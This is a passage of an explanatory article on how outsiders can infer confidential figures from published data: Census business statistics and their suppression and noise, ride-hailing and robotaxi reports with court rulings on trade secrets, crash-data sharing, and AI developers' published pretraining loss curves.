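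They had more to work with than the totals, because the Bureau gave a range for each hidden cell, such as 0–19, 20–99 or 100–249 employees. In the table above, ranges like these would narrow the possible values of *w* from 50–130 to 100–110. County B's timber cell falls in the 20–99 range, so *b* is at least 20 and *w* is at most 110. County A's timber cell falls in the 100–249 range, so *w* is at least 100.

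For each industry *i* and area *g*, Eckert and colleagues looked for an employment figure *x* between the published lower and upper limits, *l* and *u*. Detailed industries had to add up to broader ones, counties to states, and states to the nation. Many solutions usually fit, so they chose the one closest to the middle of the ranges:

$$\min \sum_{i,g}\left|\,x_{ig}-\frac{l_{ig}+u_{ig}}{2}\,\right| .$$

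Each year's problem had five to seven million unknowns and took about 20 minutes to solve on a university computing cluster. In 14 of the years, errors in the Bureau's files made the problem unsolvable until the program adjusted some of the published limits.

Some hidden values can be worked out almost exactly from the published figures. In 2010, Autauga County, Alabama, had 33 employees in farm support and forestry as a whole, including 27 in forestry and logging. The count for the one remaining branch was hidden and given only as a range of 0–19, but subtraction gives 33 − 27 = 6. The published figures by then contained up to 2 per cent noise, so the answer could be anywhere from 4.7 to 7.3.

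Nobody outside the Bureau can say how accurate the other estimates are, because the true values are secret. Eckert and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that their figures match them. Their county estimates add up to the national total exactly until 1997, to within about 1 per cent until 2002 and to within half a per cent after that, but the constraints push them towards that result even if individual cells are wrong. They also compared their data with a set that other economists had built with Isserman and Westervelt's approach. The correlation was as low as about 96 per cent in the earlier years and above 99.5 per cent after 2002. That comparison included cells the Bureau had never hidden, and both sets used the same published totals, so it does not measure the error in a hidden cell.

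Most of the estimates are at the middle of the published range, which suggests that the totals did little to narrow the range for those cells. A cell with a range of 20–99 gets an estimate of about 60, which is three times the true figure if that figure is 20. The method is good enough for regional research but poor at exposing individual firms, except in cells like Autauga's. Before 2017 the Bureau also published the number of establishments in every cell, so a reader could tell when a narrow estimate described a single employer.

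### Multiplying each firm's data by noise

From 2007 the Bureau changed the data before adding them up. It multiplied each establishment's employment and payroll by a random factor and kept the size of the typical change secret. In the example in *Methods for Tabular Data*, the change is about 10 per cent, so each factor is close to either 1.1 or 0.9. The Bureau changed the figures for all of a company's sites in the same direction, so that the changes would not cancel out in the company's total. One company's four sites might get factors of 1.12, 1.09, 1.10 and 1.11, which would change its total by about 10 per cent too. Across many companies the increases and decreases largely cancel.

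Multiplying each sawmill's figure by exactly 1.1 or 0.9 makes the second mill's estimate of the largest mill much less accurate. If the largest and smallest mills get 1.1 and the second gets 0.9, the published total is 77 + 26.1 + 1.1 = 104.2. The second mill subtracts its true 29 and gets 75.2, which is 7 per cent too high. Over all the combinations, its error runs from 4 to 16 per cent, against 1.4 per cent without noise. The tables still add up because the Bureau alters the records before summing them, and subtracting one published figure from another gives only another noisy figure.

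Each published figure carried a flag showing whether the distortion was under 2 per cent, 2 to 5 per cent, or more. Eckert and colleagues report that between 2007 and 2016 about 60 per cent of county entries carried the lowest flag and about 10 per cent the middle one, and that the Bureau withheld another 20 per cent. This low share is hard to reconcile with their finding that the Bureau hid more than half of the most detailed cells. The 60 per cent may include many broad industry groups, where noise cancels out most.

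Seeman and colleagues object that this kind of noise has no formal guarantee and can reveal facts about large firms with certainty. The protection depends on the office keeping its factors secret. If a reader learned that every factor lies between 0.88 and 0.92 or between 1.08 and 1.12, a published figure of 110 for a single establishment would mean a true figure of 98–102 or 120–125, and a reader who roughly knew the firm's size could tell which.

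### Dropping cells with fewer than three establishments

Beginning with the 2017 data, the Bureau left out every cell with fewer than three establishments. It had previously published the number of establishments in such a cell and a range for its employment. Researchers can no longer tell whether a county with no published sawmill cell has two sawmills or none, and Eckert and colleagues say they cannot apply their method directly to the new files.

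As with the quartile rule in the Agri Stats judgment, the minimum of three applies to sites, not companies, so one company could own all three sites in a published cell. In that case, the noise protects the company because it moves the figures for all its sites in the same direction.

### Privacy that weakens as a firm grows

In April 2023 the Census Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023) proposed replacing the multipliers with a method that had a mathematical privacy guarantee. Ordinary differential privacy works poorly for such data. Seeman and colleagues give the example of four retailers that employ 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 people. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one retailer, so the office first caps how much each record can add to the total. A cap of 10 cuts the total from 1,020 to 30. A cap of 1,000 leaves the total at 1,020 but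 requires enough noise to hide a 1,000-person employer.

Their alternative, per-record differential privacy, lets the guarantee vary with the record. The office publishes a function *P* that gives the maximum privacy loss for any possible record *r*. For two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in that record, the method *M* must satisfy

$$D_\alpha\big(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')\big) \le \alpha\,P(r)\quad\text{for every } \alpha>1 .$$

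The left-hand side, the Rényi divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of possible results are. A larger *P*(*r*) means weaker protection. In one example, *P* rises by a fixed amount, ρ, for every 50 employees or part of 50, so an establishment with 150 employees has three times the privacy loss of one with 50. The function is public, but only the firm knows its own size and therefore its own loss.

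Seeman and colleagues achieve this by splitting large records into smaller ones. With pieces of 50 employees, the 1,000-person retailer becomes 20 records, and the office adds only enough noise to hide one piece. Under the basic version of the method, a firm split into *k* pieces has a privacy loss of *k*²ρ, so the loss is nine times as large with three pieces and 400 times as large with 20.

To hide a contribution of size Δ, the noise needs a standard deviation of Δ/√(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1 and pieces of 50 employees, that is about 112 employees. Ordinary differential privacy with a cap of 1,000 would need about 2,240, more than twice the retail total. With a standard deviation of 112, a reader who knows the other three retailers' figures could estimate the largest to within about 22 per cent, 19 times out of 20. The same noise would hide a shop with five employees, but a 10,000-person employer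 could be estimated to within about 2 per cent.

Later work has looked for a better balance between large and small firms. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) tests further mechanisms on simulated County Business Patterns data. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), which concerns a quarterly count of US jobs and wages, measures the distance between two possible sizes of a firm by the difference in their square roots, so 100 employees is as far from 121 as 10,000 is from 10,201. Larger firms get a wider margin of protection in absolute terms, which splitting into fixed pieces does not give them, but a narrower one as a percentage of their size. A drawback is that the amount of noise depends on the confidential data, so the office cannot tell users exactly how much there is.

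The Census Bureau tested its proposed differential privacy method in *Demonstration Tables for New Differential Privacy Methodology for Disclosure Avoidance*, using artificial records built from figures it had already published. The basic tables withheld negative values, which appear when noise pushes a small total below zero. The Bureau kept the multipliers in the regular series, including the 2023 data it released in June 2025.

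### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited noise in all new statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening, or publishing less detail through rounding, broader groups or ranges, the preferred protection and allows suppression only as a last resort. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) describes an event where Census Bureau officials said they understood the aim to be public trust, since noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts object that without noise the Census Bureau will struggle to publish useful figures for small areas while keeping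 people's information confidential.

The ban affects business data unevenly. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (August 2026) explains that most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will not change. For County Business Patterns, it says only that the Bureau is "exploring alternatives". The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each year's data usually come out 14 to 18 months after the year ends. On that schedule, the 2024 data would have come out in the first half of 2026, but they do not appear to have been released by early December.

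If the Bureau returned to suppression, readers could again use the totals to put bounds on hidden cells. The order's preference for ranges could make this problem worse, because Eckert and colleagues used exact totals together with a range for each hidden cell. The Bureau could also round the totals, which would loosen the bounds, or publish fewer industries for small counties. Either change would lose the most information in rural areas, where one employer often makes up most of a cell.

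## Ride-hailing and robotaxi fleets: what reports to regulators show about coverage and dispatch

Cities and states that license ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft often require them to report what their vehicles do. Robotaxi companies, whose cars drive themselves, must also report crashes. Unlike a statistical office, a transport regulator sometimes publishes each company's report separately. Rivals then know whose figures they are reading, but they still have to work out how many cars the company ran, where it sent them and how it chose which passenger to collect next.

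### Estimating a fleet from trip counts

Suppose a company reports 1,200 trips in an hour, and an average trip lasts 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. At any moment, about 1,200 × 0.3 = 360 of its cars are carrying passengers. If cars are occupied 60 per cent of the time, the company has about 360 / 0.6 = 600 cars on the road. In general, with λ trips an hour, an average duration of *d* hours and an occupied share of *u*, the fleet is

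$$N = \frac{\lambda d}{u} .$$

The top of the fraction comes from Little's law, a result from the study of queues: the average number of customers in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one stays.

Only the trip count has to come from the report. If the report also gives pickup and drop-off zones, anyone with a map can estimate the duration. *Optimal privacy control for transport network data sharing* (He and Chow, 2020) mentions Uber Movement, a programme through which Uber itself published average travel times. The occupied share is harder to find, but a rival can estimate it better than the public can, because it knows how busy its own cars are in the same city at the same hour. If it guesses 55 to 65 per cent, the estimate ranges from 655 cars down to 554.

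Other errors can be larger. If passengers share cars and each journey serves 1.5 bookings on average, then 1,200 bookings are only 800 journeys, and the same calculation gives 400 cars. A monthly total also averages out the busy hours. A company with 432,000 trips in a 30-day month averages 600 an hour, which implies 300 cars, even if it has 600 on the road at the evening peak. Random noise in the published counts would make the estimate even less precise.

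For a ride-hailing company, the result is the number of drivers at work, some of whom also use a rival's app. A robotaxi company runs its own cars, so the result roughly shows how much it has invested in the city.

### Coverage, unmet demand and empty cars

Totals broken down by zone also show where a company operates. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Granting, in Part, the Motions of Uber Technologies* (2021) describes the annual reports that ride-hailing companies file in that state. The reports give the ZIP code and census block where each trip began and ended, with the date and time, and cover requests whether or not drivers accepted them.

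A ZIP code with no pickups all year is probably outside the company's service area, although it may just have no demand for rides. Refused requests help distinguish the two. If people in a zone made 500 requests in a week and drivers accepted 300, a rival can tell that at least 200 requests went unserved. The Commission collects these figures to check that companies serve every neighbourhood without discrimination, but competitors can also use them to decide where to send cars.

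Comparing pickups with drop-offs shows how a company moves its empty cars. Suppose that in the hour with 1,200 trips, a suburb has 500 pickups and 300 drop-offs, the city centre has 300 pickups and 500 drop-offs, and the other zones balance. The suburb loses 200 cars an hour, so the company has to bring back 200 empty ones to keep the number there steady. If each return takes 0.3 hours, about 60 cars are returning at any moment. The other 180 of the 240 unoccupied cars in the fleet of 600 are driving to a pickup, waiting or charging.

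The calculation works better for robotaxis than for human drivers, who may log off in the city centre and go home. Changes in the acceptance rate over the morning also give a clue about dispatch policy. If drivers or cars accept 95 per cent of the suburb's requests as soon as the morning rush starts, the company has probably placed cars there in advance. If the rate starts low and climbs, the company is probably reacting to requests as they arrive.

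### Working out routing rules from one route

A rival can learn much more from the order in which a vehicle makes its stops, as He and Chow showed. In their example, a shared taxi with room for two passengers collected and dropped off passenger 1, then passenger 3, then passenger 2, never carrying two at once. If the operator had given equal weight to travel cost, passengers' time in the car and passengers' waiting time, the taxi would have carried passengers 3 and 2 together and dropped both off before collecting passenger 1. The operator must therefore have used different weights.

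A technique called inverse optimisation estimates them. Ordinary route planning starts with the weights and finds the best route, and inverse optimisation starts with the route and finds weights that would make it the best one. Let *C* be the total travel cost, *R* the passengers' total ride time and *W* a measure of their waiting time. The attacker looks for the weights γ, α and β closest to a starting guess for which the observed route minimises

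$$\gamma C + \alpha R + \beta W .$$

The search runs as follows:

1. Start with equal weights, γ = α = β = 1.
2. Find the best route under the current weights.
3. If that route scores better than the observed one, add a condition that the observed route must score at least as well, and find the nearest weights that meet every condition so far.
4. Repeat until no route beats the observed one.

In the example, the search ended after four rounds with γ = 1, α = 2.13 and β = 0.02. A competitor would conclude that the operator gives great weight to passengers' time in the car and very little to their time waiting for it. He and Chow list other rules that an attacker might recover from such data, including limits on detours, preferred destinations and how far ahead the operator plans for future requests. An attacker would need repeated observations to find the operator's time windows, the periods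 in which it promises to pick people up.

The estimate has more decimal places than its precision justifies, because several sets of weights may produce the same route and the method picks the one nearest the starting guess. More routes would narrow the range of possible weights. The method also assumes that the attacker has chosen the right form of planning problem, but a competitor that runs a similar service will have a good idea of that form.

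Zone totals do not give the order of stops, so they would not support this attack, but detailed trip records might. In California's reports, a shared ride has a separate waybill number for each passenger, with columns for up to seven. A reader could use these numbers to group the passengers who shared a car, then use the times and census blocks to put the stops in order.

### Hiding a route among decoys

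He and Chow's remedy is a form of *k*-anonymity, a standard under which nobody can tell a record apart from at least *k* − 1 others. When a city agency or researcher asks for a route, the system draws one at random from a set that contains the true route and several invented ones. It chooses the probability *x* of drawing each route to make the set as even as possible, by maximising the entropy

$$E = -\sum_{k} x_k \ln x_k .$$

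With three routes and no other conditions, each gets a probability of one third and the entropy is 1.099. But the agency needs useful data, so the system also has to keep each passenger's expected ride time within a tolerance of the true time. The operator will want a wider tolerance than the agency.

The invented routes must also look real. He and Chow ran inverse optimisation on each and discarded those that only zero weights could explain, such as routes that wander back and forth for no reason. Their results show how hard it is to meet all these conditions together:

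| Test | Routes in the set | Chance of drawing the true route | Chance of drawing the likeliest decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car, no realism check | 10 | 33% | 34% |
| One car, realism check | 8 | 62% | 10% |
| Two cars, realism check | 3 | 79% | 10% |
| Simulated Long Island route, 20% tolerance | 5 | 42% | 22% |
| Simulated Long Island route, 30% tolerance | 5 | 21% | 22% |

In the middle three rows, an attacker who can repeat the query can find the true route by picking the one that comes up most often. The first row is less safe than it looks, because eight of its ten routes fail the realism check, including the most likely decoy. An attacker who ran the same check would be left with the true route at 33 per cent and a decoy at 13, and would guess right about 72 per cent of the time. Only the last row hides the route well, but it requires the agency to accept ride times that may be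 wrong by 30 per cent.

He and Chow judged protection by the error in an attacker's estimate of the weights. On Long Island, the standard error for the ride-time weight rose from 0.28 to 0.34 when they widened the tolerance from 20 to 30 per cent. They say they have not established a general link between the evenness of the set and this error. They simulated the vehicles but took the demand from a real household travel survey, and they tested 30 of the 1,440 routes.

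The method is slow for fuller cars. Checking one route took about a tenth of a second with two passengers and 212 seconds with five. With two passengers, there are only six possible orders of stops, so the real route is hidden among few alternatives. According to He and Chow, time may also offer some protection, because old routes reveal less about a company that keeps changing its algorithms.

### Whether trip figures are trade secrets

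Companies have asked courts and regulators to keep such reports from the public. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which California and many other states have adopted, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Three disputes depended on whether trip figures meet that definition and whether meeting it is enough to keep them from the public.

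The Florida dispute was over Uber's monthly reports to Broward County on its pickups and drop-offs at the airport and seaport there. The reports gave the totals, the fees due, and the time and coordinates of every pickup and drop-off, with part of the driver's number plate. Yellow Cab, a taxi company, requested the reports, and the county withheld what Uber had marked as secret, as its contract with Uber required. A trial judge at first treated everything as a trade secret, then inspected the documents and ordered the release of the pickup totals and fees.

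Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld that order in *Rasier-DC, LLC v. B&L Service, Inc.* (2018). It relied on an earlier federal ruling that Lyft's pricing algorithms were secret but the revenue they produced was not. It also held that a government agent's promise of confidentiality cannot make a public record private. The court explained in a footnote that the totals would not reveal Uber's fares, because the price, the driver's pay and Uber's share differ between its services. The totals would not reveal how long the trips were either.

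The footnote is right about the fleet, since the estimate needs a duration and a monthly total doesn't include one. The court was less convincing when it found nothing to indicate that the totals would give Yellow Cab an advantage. Yellow Cab knew its own airport pickups, so it could use Uber's monthly totals to calculate the two companies' relative shares and track how they changed. Uber's Florida spokesman told Muñoz (2018) that the company was disappointed but that trip-by-trip data remained protected. The state's highest court declined to take the case, according to CBS News' *Florida Supreme Court Turns Down Uber Records Case* (2018).

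According to Courthouse News, ride-hailing companies in Seattle reported their total rides each quarter and the percentage in each ZIP code, along with pickup and drop-off ZIP codes and collisions. Multiplying the total by a ZIP code's percentage gives the number of rides there. A trial judge ruled that the reports were trade secrets and barred their release. The Washington Supreme Court reversed that order by five votes to four in *Lyft, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2018). The majority accepted that the reports were trade secrets, though it called the question close, but held that this did not automatically exempt them from release. To block release, the companies had to show that it was clearly against the public interest and would do them substantial and irreparable harm.

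The judges saw a strong public interest in the reports. Justice Debra Stephens cited a study that found longer waits for African-American passengers in Seattle, and wrote that the trial judge was wrong to expect the public to rely on the city to police such discrimination. Government Technology quoted the companies' side as saying that the judges had agreed the records were secret and that it looked forward to arguing the matter again before the trial judge.

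California's ruling of November 2021 went furthest towards disclosure. Uber, Lyft and two smaller services asked the Commission to keep most of their trip data confidential. Uber argued that rivals could learn its mix of products and how many people used its shared rides. Lyft said rivals could work out its market share, pricing and marketing, and judge its promotions by comparing them with ride numbers. HopSkipDrive, which mainly carries children, feared that competitors would target its customers. Nomad Transit, which runs shared rides, said rivals could use detailed trip data to reverse engineer the algorithms that match passengers and plan routes.

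The administrative law judge rejected all four claims. The companies had not devised the data set, because the Commission chose its columns and the federal government drew the ZIP codes and census blocks. They had not put a value on secrecy or shown that any competitor had sought the data, and the judge called that idea "speculative at best". Lyft said a company had asked to buy anonymised trip data, but that company was not a competitor. The judge also refused to consider articles about the market for such data because their authors had not given sworn statements.

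Lyft also objected on constitutional grounds that publication would be an unreasonable search and a taking of its property. The judge answered that companies in a closely regulated industry can expect less privacy, that the Commission had never promised secrecy, and that Lyft could go on using its data as before. But the ruling allowed companies to withhold exact coordinates, drivers' details, and some facts about accidents, such as insurance payments.

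| | Florida, 2018 | Washington, 2018 | California, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Public | Trade secrets, but not automatically exempt | Public |
| Trip records | Trade secrets | Not at issue | Public, without coordinates |
| What a company must show to keep figures secret | That secrecy has independent economic value | Harm to itself and no public interest in release | All elements of a trade secret, with specific evidence |

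The California judge's answer on promotions is the weakest part of the ruling. The judge reasoned that trip records do not show why a passenger took a ride, which might have been for a date or a shift at work. But a competitor can estimate a promotion's effect, which is a firm-level secret, without knowing passengers' individual reasons, because those average out. Suppose Lyft advertises a discount in five ZIP codes and its rides there rise from 10,000 to 11,500 a week, while rides in similar areas nearby rise by 5 per cent. About 500 of the extra rides would probably have happened anyway, so the discount brought in about 1,000.

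Nomad's argument also has more support than the judge allowed, since He and Chow had shown how to infer routing rules from the routes they produce. The judge relied on a distinction between an algorithm and its output that courts had drawn in a case about Lyft's total revenue. A revenue total contains very little information about the pricing algorithm behind it, but a large set of shared routes contains a lot about the algorithm that chose them. Nomad's case was still weakened because it operated in only one Californian city, West Sacramento, and could not name a competitor that wanted its data.

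Uber and Lyft had over 99 per cent of the Californian market, so each could have closely estimated the other's figures by subtracting its own from a combined total.

### Tesla's crash reports

There are far fewer robotaxi crash reports than trip records, and the dispute over them has been about text as well as numbers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, collects and publishes reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. A report gives facts such as the date, the city and any injuries, along with a narrative of what happened. Tesla, which began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, withheld its narratives as confidential business information.

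Outsiders could still count the crashes, but to calculate a crash rate they had to estimate the distance driven from Tesla's other disclosures, because the crash reports do not give it. They counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles.

The mileage estimate is one source of error. If the true distance was 700,000 miles, the rate would be one crash every 50,000 miles, and at 900,000 miles it would be one every 64,000. Chance is a larger source of error because there were so few crashes. If crashes happen at random, a count of 14 is consistent with an underlying average of about 8 to 23, or one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

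The rate also counts a car that hit something the same as a stationary car that another driver hit. Only the narratives can distinguish the two cases, so by withholding the narratives, Tesla left the public with a cruder and possibly harsher measure of its safety. People also do not report many minor collisions, which complicates comparisons with human drivers.

The mileage gives some indication of fleet size. If a robotaxi covers 100 miles a day, 800,000 miles is 8,000 days of driving by one car, or 40 cars running for 200 days. Crash counts alone are a poor guide to mileage. If four crashes occurred in the following month at exactly the same rate per mile, the best estimate of that month's mileage would be 230,000 miles, but anything from about 60,000 to 590,000 would be plausible. These estimates improve as a fleet grows and the crash count rises.

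In May 2026, 17 narratives of crashes involving Tesla's cars became public, and two of them involved remote operators, staff who can step in from a distance. A crash count could not have shown that the service uses remote operators or that they were involved in crashes. Their share of the crashes reveals little about how much they contribute to crashes without data on how often they step in and how hard the situations are when they do. A rival with its own remote staff would understand those situations best, and could look in the other 15 narratives for the kinds of streets and manoeuvres that gave Tesla's cars trouble.

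### Why companies hold back crash data

Engineers in the industry worry about exposing their cars' weak points. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023 who worked with safety data, each at a different organisation developing self-driving cars. Earlier research had mostly blamed technical obstacles and privacy law for the lack of data sharing. The interviewees thought both were manageable, since their companies already blurred faces and had systems for handling large volumes of data. Some regarded privacy as an excuse.

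They were more concerned that the data would expose how their companies worked, in four respects:

- **What the company counts as dangerous.** No common definition exists, so a company's choice of events to record reflects its own thinking. One engineer's team searched for a person lying on the ground, because that is how a collision with a cyclist usually ends.
- **How its systems work.** The sensors, labels and file structures in a data set give clues to the design of the machine learning models trained on it, and sometimes to prototypes the company has not released.
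- **Where its cars fail.** Engineers collect the images that a model got wrong and add similar ones to its training data, so a set of safety data is partly a list of the model's weaknesses.
- **Who is legally responsible.** Many recordings show drivers breaking the law, for example by using a phone, and drivers who feared exposure might refuse to let companies collect their data.

Companies are also reluctant to share data because it is expensive to produce. Finding the few dangerous moments in a huge volume of driving takes skilled labour, and one interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data in-house. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem would be the first to market.

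The same people thought the secrecy was wasteful. One described how many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area were collecting the same data on the same streets. Many believed that their own company led in some kind of data work but admitted that no company led in every kind. If they were right, each company could gain from sharing data, but none could be sure of getting as much as it gave.

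The study is good evidence of what practitioners fear, but it does not test whether a competitor could recover a model's design from shared data. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people willing to talk, and it reflects Western companies. Most of the fears concern camera and sensor recordings, which contain far more detail than the reports that regulators usually require. A short narrative like Tesla's contains nothing about file structures or labels, but it may well expose a failure or raise a question of liability, so those two fears bear on Tesla's decision.

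### The case for compulsory sharing

*Mutual Benefit*, by Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), argues that companies should have to share safety data from road tests. A company testing a self-driving car on a public street is experimenting on everyone nearby, and pedestrians cannot consent individually. American rules for research on people do not cover most such tests, but Goedicke and colleagues apply the three ethical principles behind those rules.

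Respect for persons normally requires consent. When people cannot give it, as in research on unconscious patients, researchers consult the community and publish their results. A city can fill the community's role only if it has the data. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks as low as they can, but when a company hides a dangerous road situation, its rivals have to discover it themselves. Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits, but companies now keep to themselves what they learn by exposing the public to risk. A similar rule already requires medical device makers to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports for competitors as well as patients.

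Goedicke and colleagues propose requiring companies to report detailed information on how their test vehicles operate, and more whenever a car crashes, nearly crashes or hands control back to a person. Companies would send the data to a trusted body, as airlines do in an American programme that pools aviation safety information. That body would hold records of every company's failures, much as Agri Stats held every processor's prices, so its staff rules and security would matter as much as what it published.

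Sandhaus and colleagues propose ways to share safety lessons without revealing design knowledge. They suggest that companies contribute dangerous road scenarios to a common simulator, where everyone could test their cars without disclosing how their own models respond. They also propose common safety benchmarks, universities as intermediaries, and laws that separate essential safety knowledge from competitive detail. Several interviewees were more willing to share with academics because this could improve their reputation with less competitive risk.

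The simulator would address much of Goedicke and colleagues' argument about risk, since a dangerous junction is dangerous for every company's cars. But the scenarios a company chose to contribute would still hint at where its cars had struggled. Removing company names would help only where several operators run similar fleets. In a city with one robotaxi service, anyone could tell whose car was in the crash.

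## AI developers: what published loss figures show about training methods

In late 2026, two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a series of pretraining losses, which measure how well successive models predict text. They did so by choice, whereas ride-hailing companies file trip reports because regulators require them. The loss figures are sensitive because a rival can use them to estimate how fast a developer's methods are improving, even though they include no training data or description of a model's design.

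### What a loss figure measures

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

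Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every token that could follow. The tester notes the probability *p* that it gave to "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over all *N* tokens in the test text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

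Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, *L*, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A developer can reduce the loss by using more computing power, choosing better training data, redesigning the model or training it more efficiently. The loss combines all these effects in one number. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心), this is why the leading laboratories have long treated their loss curves as one of their most sensitive secrets.

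### OpenAI's record and the break in 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He proposed loss as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732.

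Two days later the evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plotted 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded the unreleased model.

The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR's estimate ranges from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Two indexes that combine many tests of ability, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break at that time. In a 5 December note, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so test scores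 can rise while the loss barely changes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

The test itself may also distort the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01, so GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be real progress that the curve hides. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

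The sample is code, so the loss could also have fallen partly because OpenAI put more code into its training data. Raschka mentions the share of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices that can improve pretraining.

### Converting a fall in loss into better methods

To separate methods from hardware, a rival needs a scaling law, a formula that links loss to training compute when the methods stay the same. A common form is

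$$L(C) = L_{\min} + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where *C* is the compute, *L*ₘᵢₙ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. The part above the floor is the reducible loss. If it falls from *R*₁ to *R*₂, the fall is worth as much as multiplying compute by

$$E = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.05, a 5 per cent fall in loss is equivalent to using (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8, times as much compute. If the rival believes the developer actually used twice as much compute, it divides 2.8 by 2 and attributes the remaining factor of 1.4 to better methods.

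The same formula, applied to METR's two rates, gives very different answers depending on the assumptions. The table starts from a loss of 0.9 and converts one year's fall at each rate, using illustrative exponents and floors.

| Exponent α | Floor | Equivalent rise in compute, one year at the old rate | One year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.6 times | 45 times |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.3 times | 6.7 times |
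| 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.5 times | about 1,800 times |

Every row shows a much faster rise after the break, and hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 45-fold increase in a year. But how large a gain a rival would credit to methods depends on two numbers missing from OpenAI's curve. According to KIberblick, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that a small improvement near the minimum would be a large leap.

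Competing laboratories can make a better estimate than the public because they have trained many models and know what exponents to expect, though they cannot measure the loss floor for OpenAI's private code. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute. That chart would have shown much of the gain from methods directly, because a model trained with better methods would have a lower loss than an older one at the same compute.

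### Adding what the public already knew

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a forum user with no access to OpenAI, offered a different explanation for the break. gw noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many observers believed the company had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used computing capacity it already had.

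gw also used the labels on OpenAI's chart to estimate a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the gap is long enough for one. gw presents this as the best explanation so far, not as established fact, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

In the earlier part of the curve, GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released nearly three years before. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. If he and gw are right, the curve shows rivals which part of OpenAI's research stalled, and for how long.

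The backlog also matters for forecasts. If OpenAI's fast progress in 2026 came from improvements it had saved up, the pace should slow once it has used them. If its current methods are improving seven times as fast, the pace may last. Pachocki expects important new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If METR's new rate holds, a developer at 0.732 would reach that range in about two and a half months.

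### Wrong estimates of compute

Subtracting hardware's share works only if the compute estimate is accurate. In December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that public estimates of the compute behind its Claude models have typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These include some that were the most capable of their time.

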